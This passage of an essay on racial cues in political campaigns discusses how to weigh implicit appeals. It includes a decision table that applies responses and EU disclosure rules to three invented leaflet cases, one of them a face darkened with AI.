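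Mendelberg accepts that it must be possible to make a conservative appeal on crime or welfare that isn't racial. But her strict standard calls for white people in the unflattering role, so a campaign writing about a real crime by a Black man could meet it only by leaving him out or changing the example.

These objections are much stronger against fines and bans than against published opinions, which other people can dispute. It makes sense to penalize only factual violations, such as hiding a required disclosure or destroying originals that the law says to keep, and to leave the meaning of a cue to open argument. Still, a newspaper that wrongly calls a candidate racist may damage her as much as a fine would, so it should print her reply and correct mistakes as prominently as it made the charge.

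### Three cases

The decision table applies these responses to three invented cases from earlier. One is the "Soft on crime" leaflet, assuming the campaign used AI to darken the face. The others are Lee Marsh's promise of apartments for "local families" and the six leaflets that each used an unaltered photograph from the darkest quarter of those available.

| | Darkened face | "Local families" | Dark photographs |
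|---|---|---|---|
| **What is established** | Someone treated the face differently from the background | Some readers hear a claim about outsiders | Chance is an unlikely explanation for the choices |
| **What is uncertain** | Who decided on the edit and why | Whether most voters hear it, and which outsiders they have in mind | Whether the campaign chose for skin tone, expression or general gloom |
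| **First step** | Ask the campaign for the original and an explanation | Ask for the housing rules and test the phrase on more readers | Compare expressions, and the campaign's pictures of its own candidate |
| **Public response** | Publish both versions, describe the edit, then say what it may imply | Report the different readings, suggest plainer wording and make no accusation | Show the whole set of photographs and describe the pattern |
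| **Useful disclosure** | "Face darkened, background unchanged" | The earlier draft and any versions sent to other voters | The photographs that the campaign passed over |
| **EU rules** | The AI output needs a machine-readable mark, a visible label depends on context, and Article 5 probably doesn't apply | Probably none | Probably none |
| **Who should judge** | An image analyst for the edit, a mixed panel for its meaning | Readers from the different audiences, with their disagreements published | A mixed panel that doesn't know which campaign chose the photographs |
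| **What would change the response** | Evidence that an automatic portrait tool darkened the face | A larger test in which "local" makes no difference | Equally dark pictures of the campaign's own candidate |
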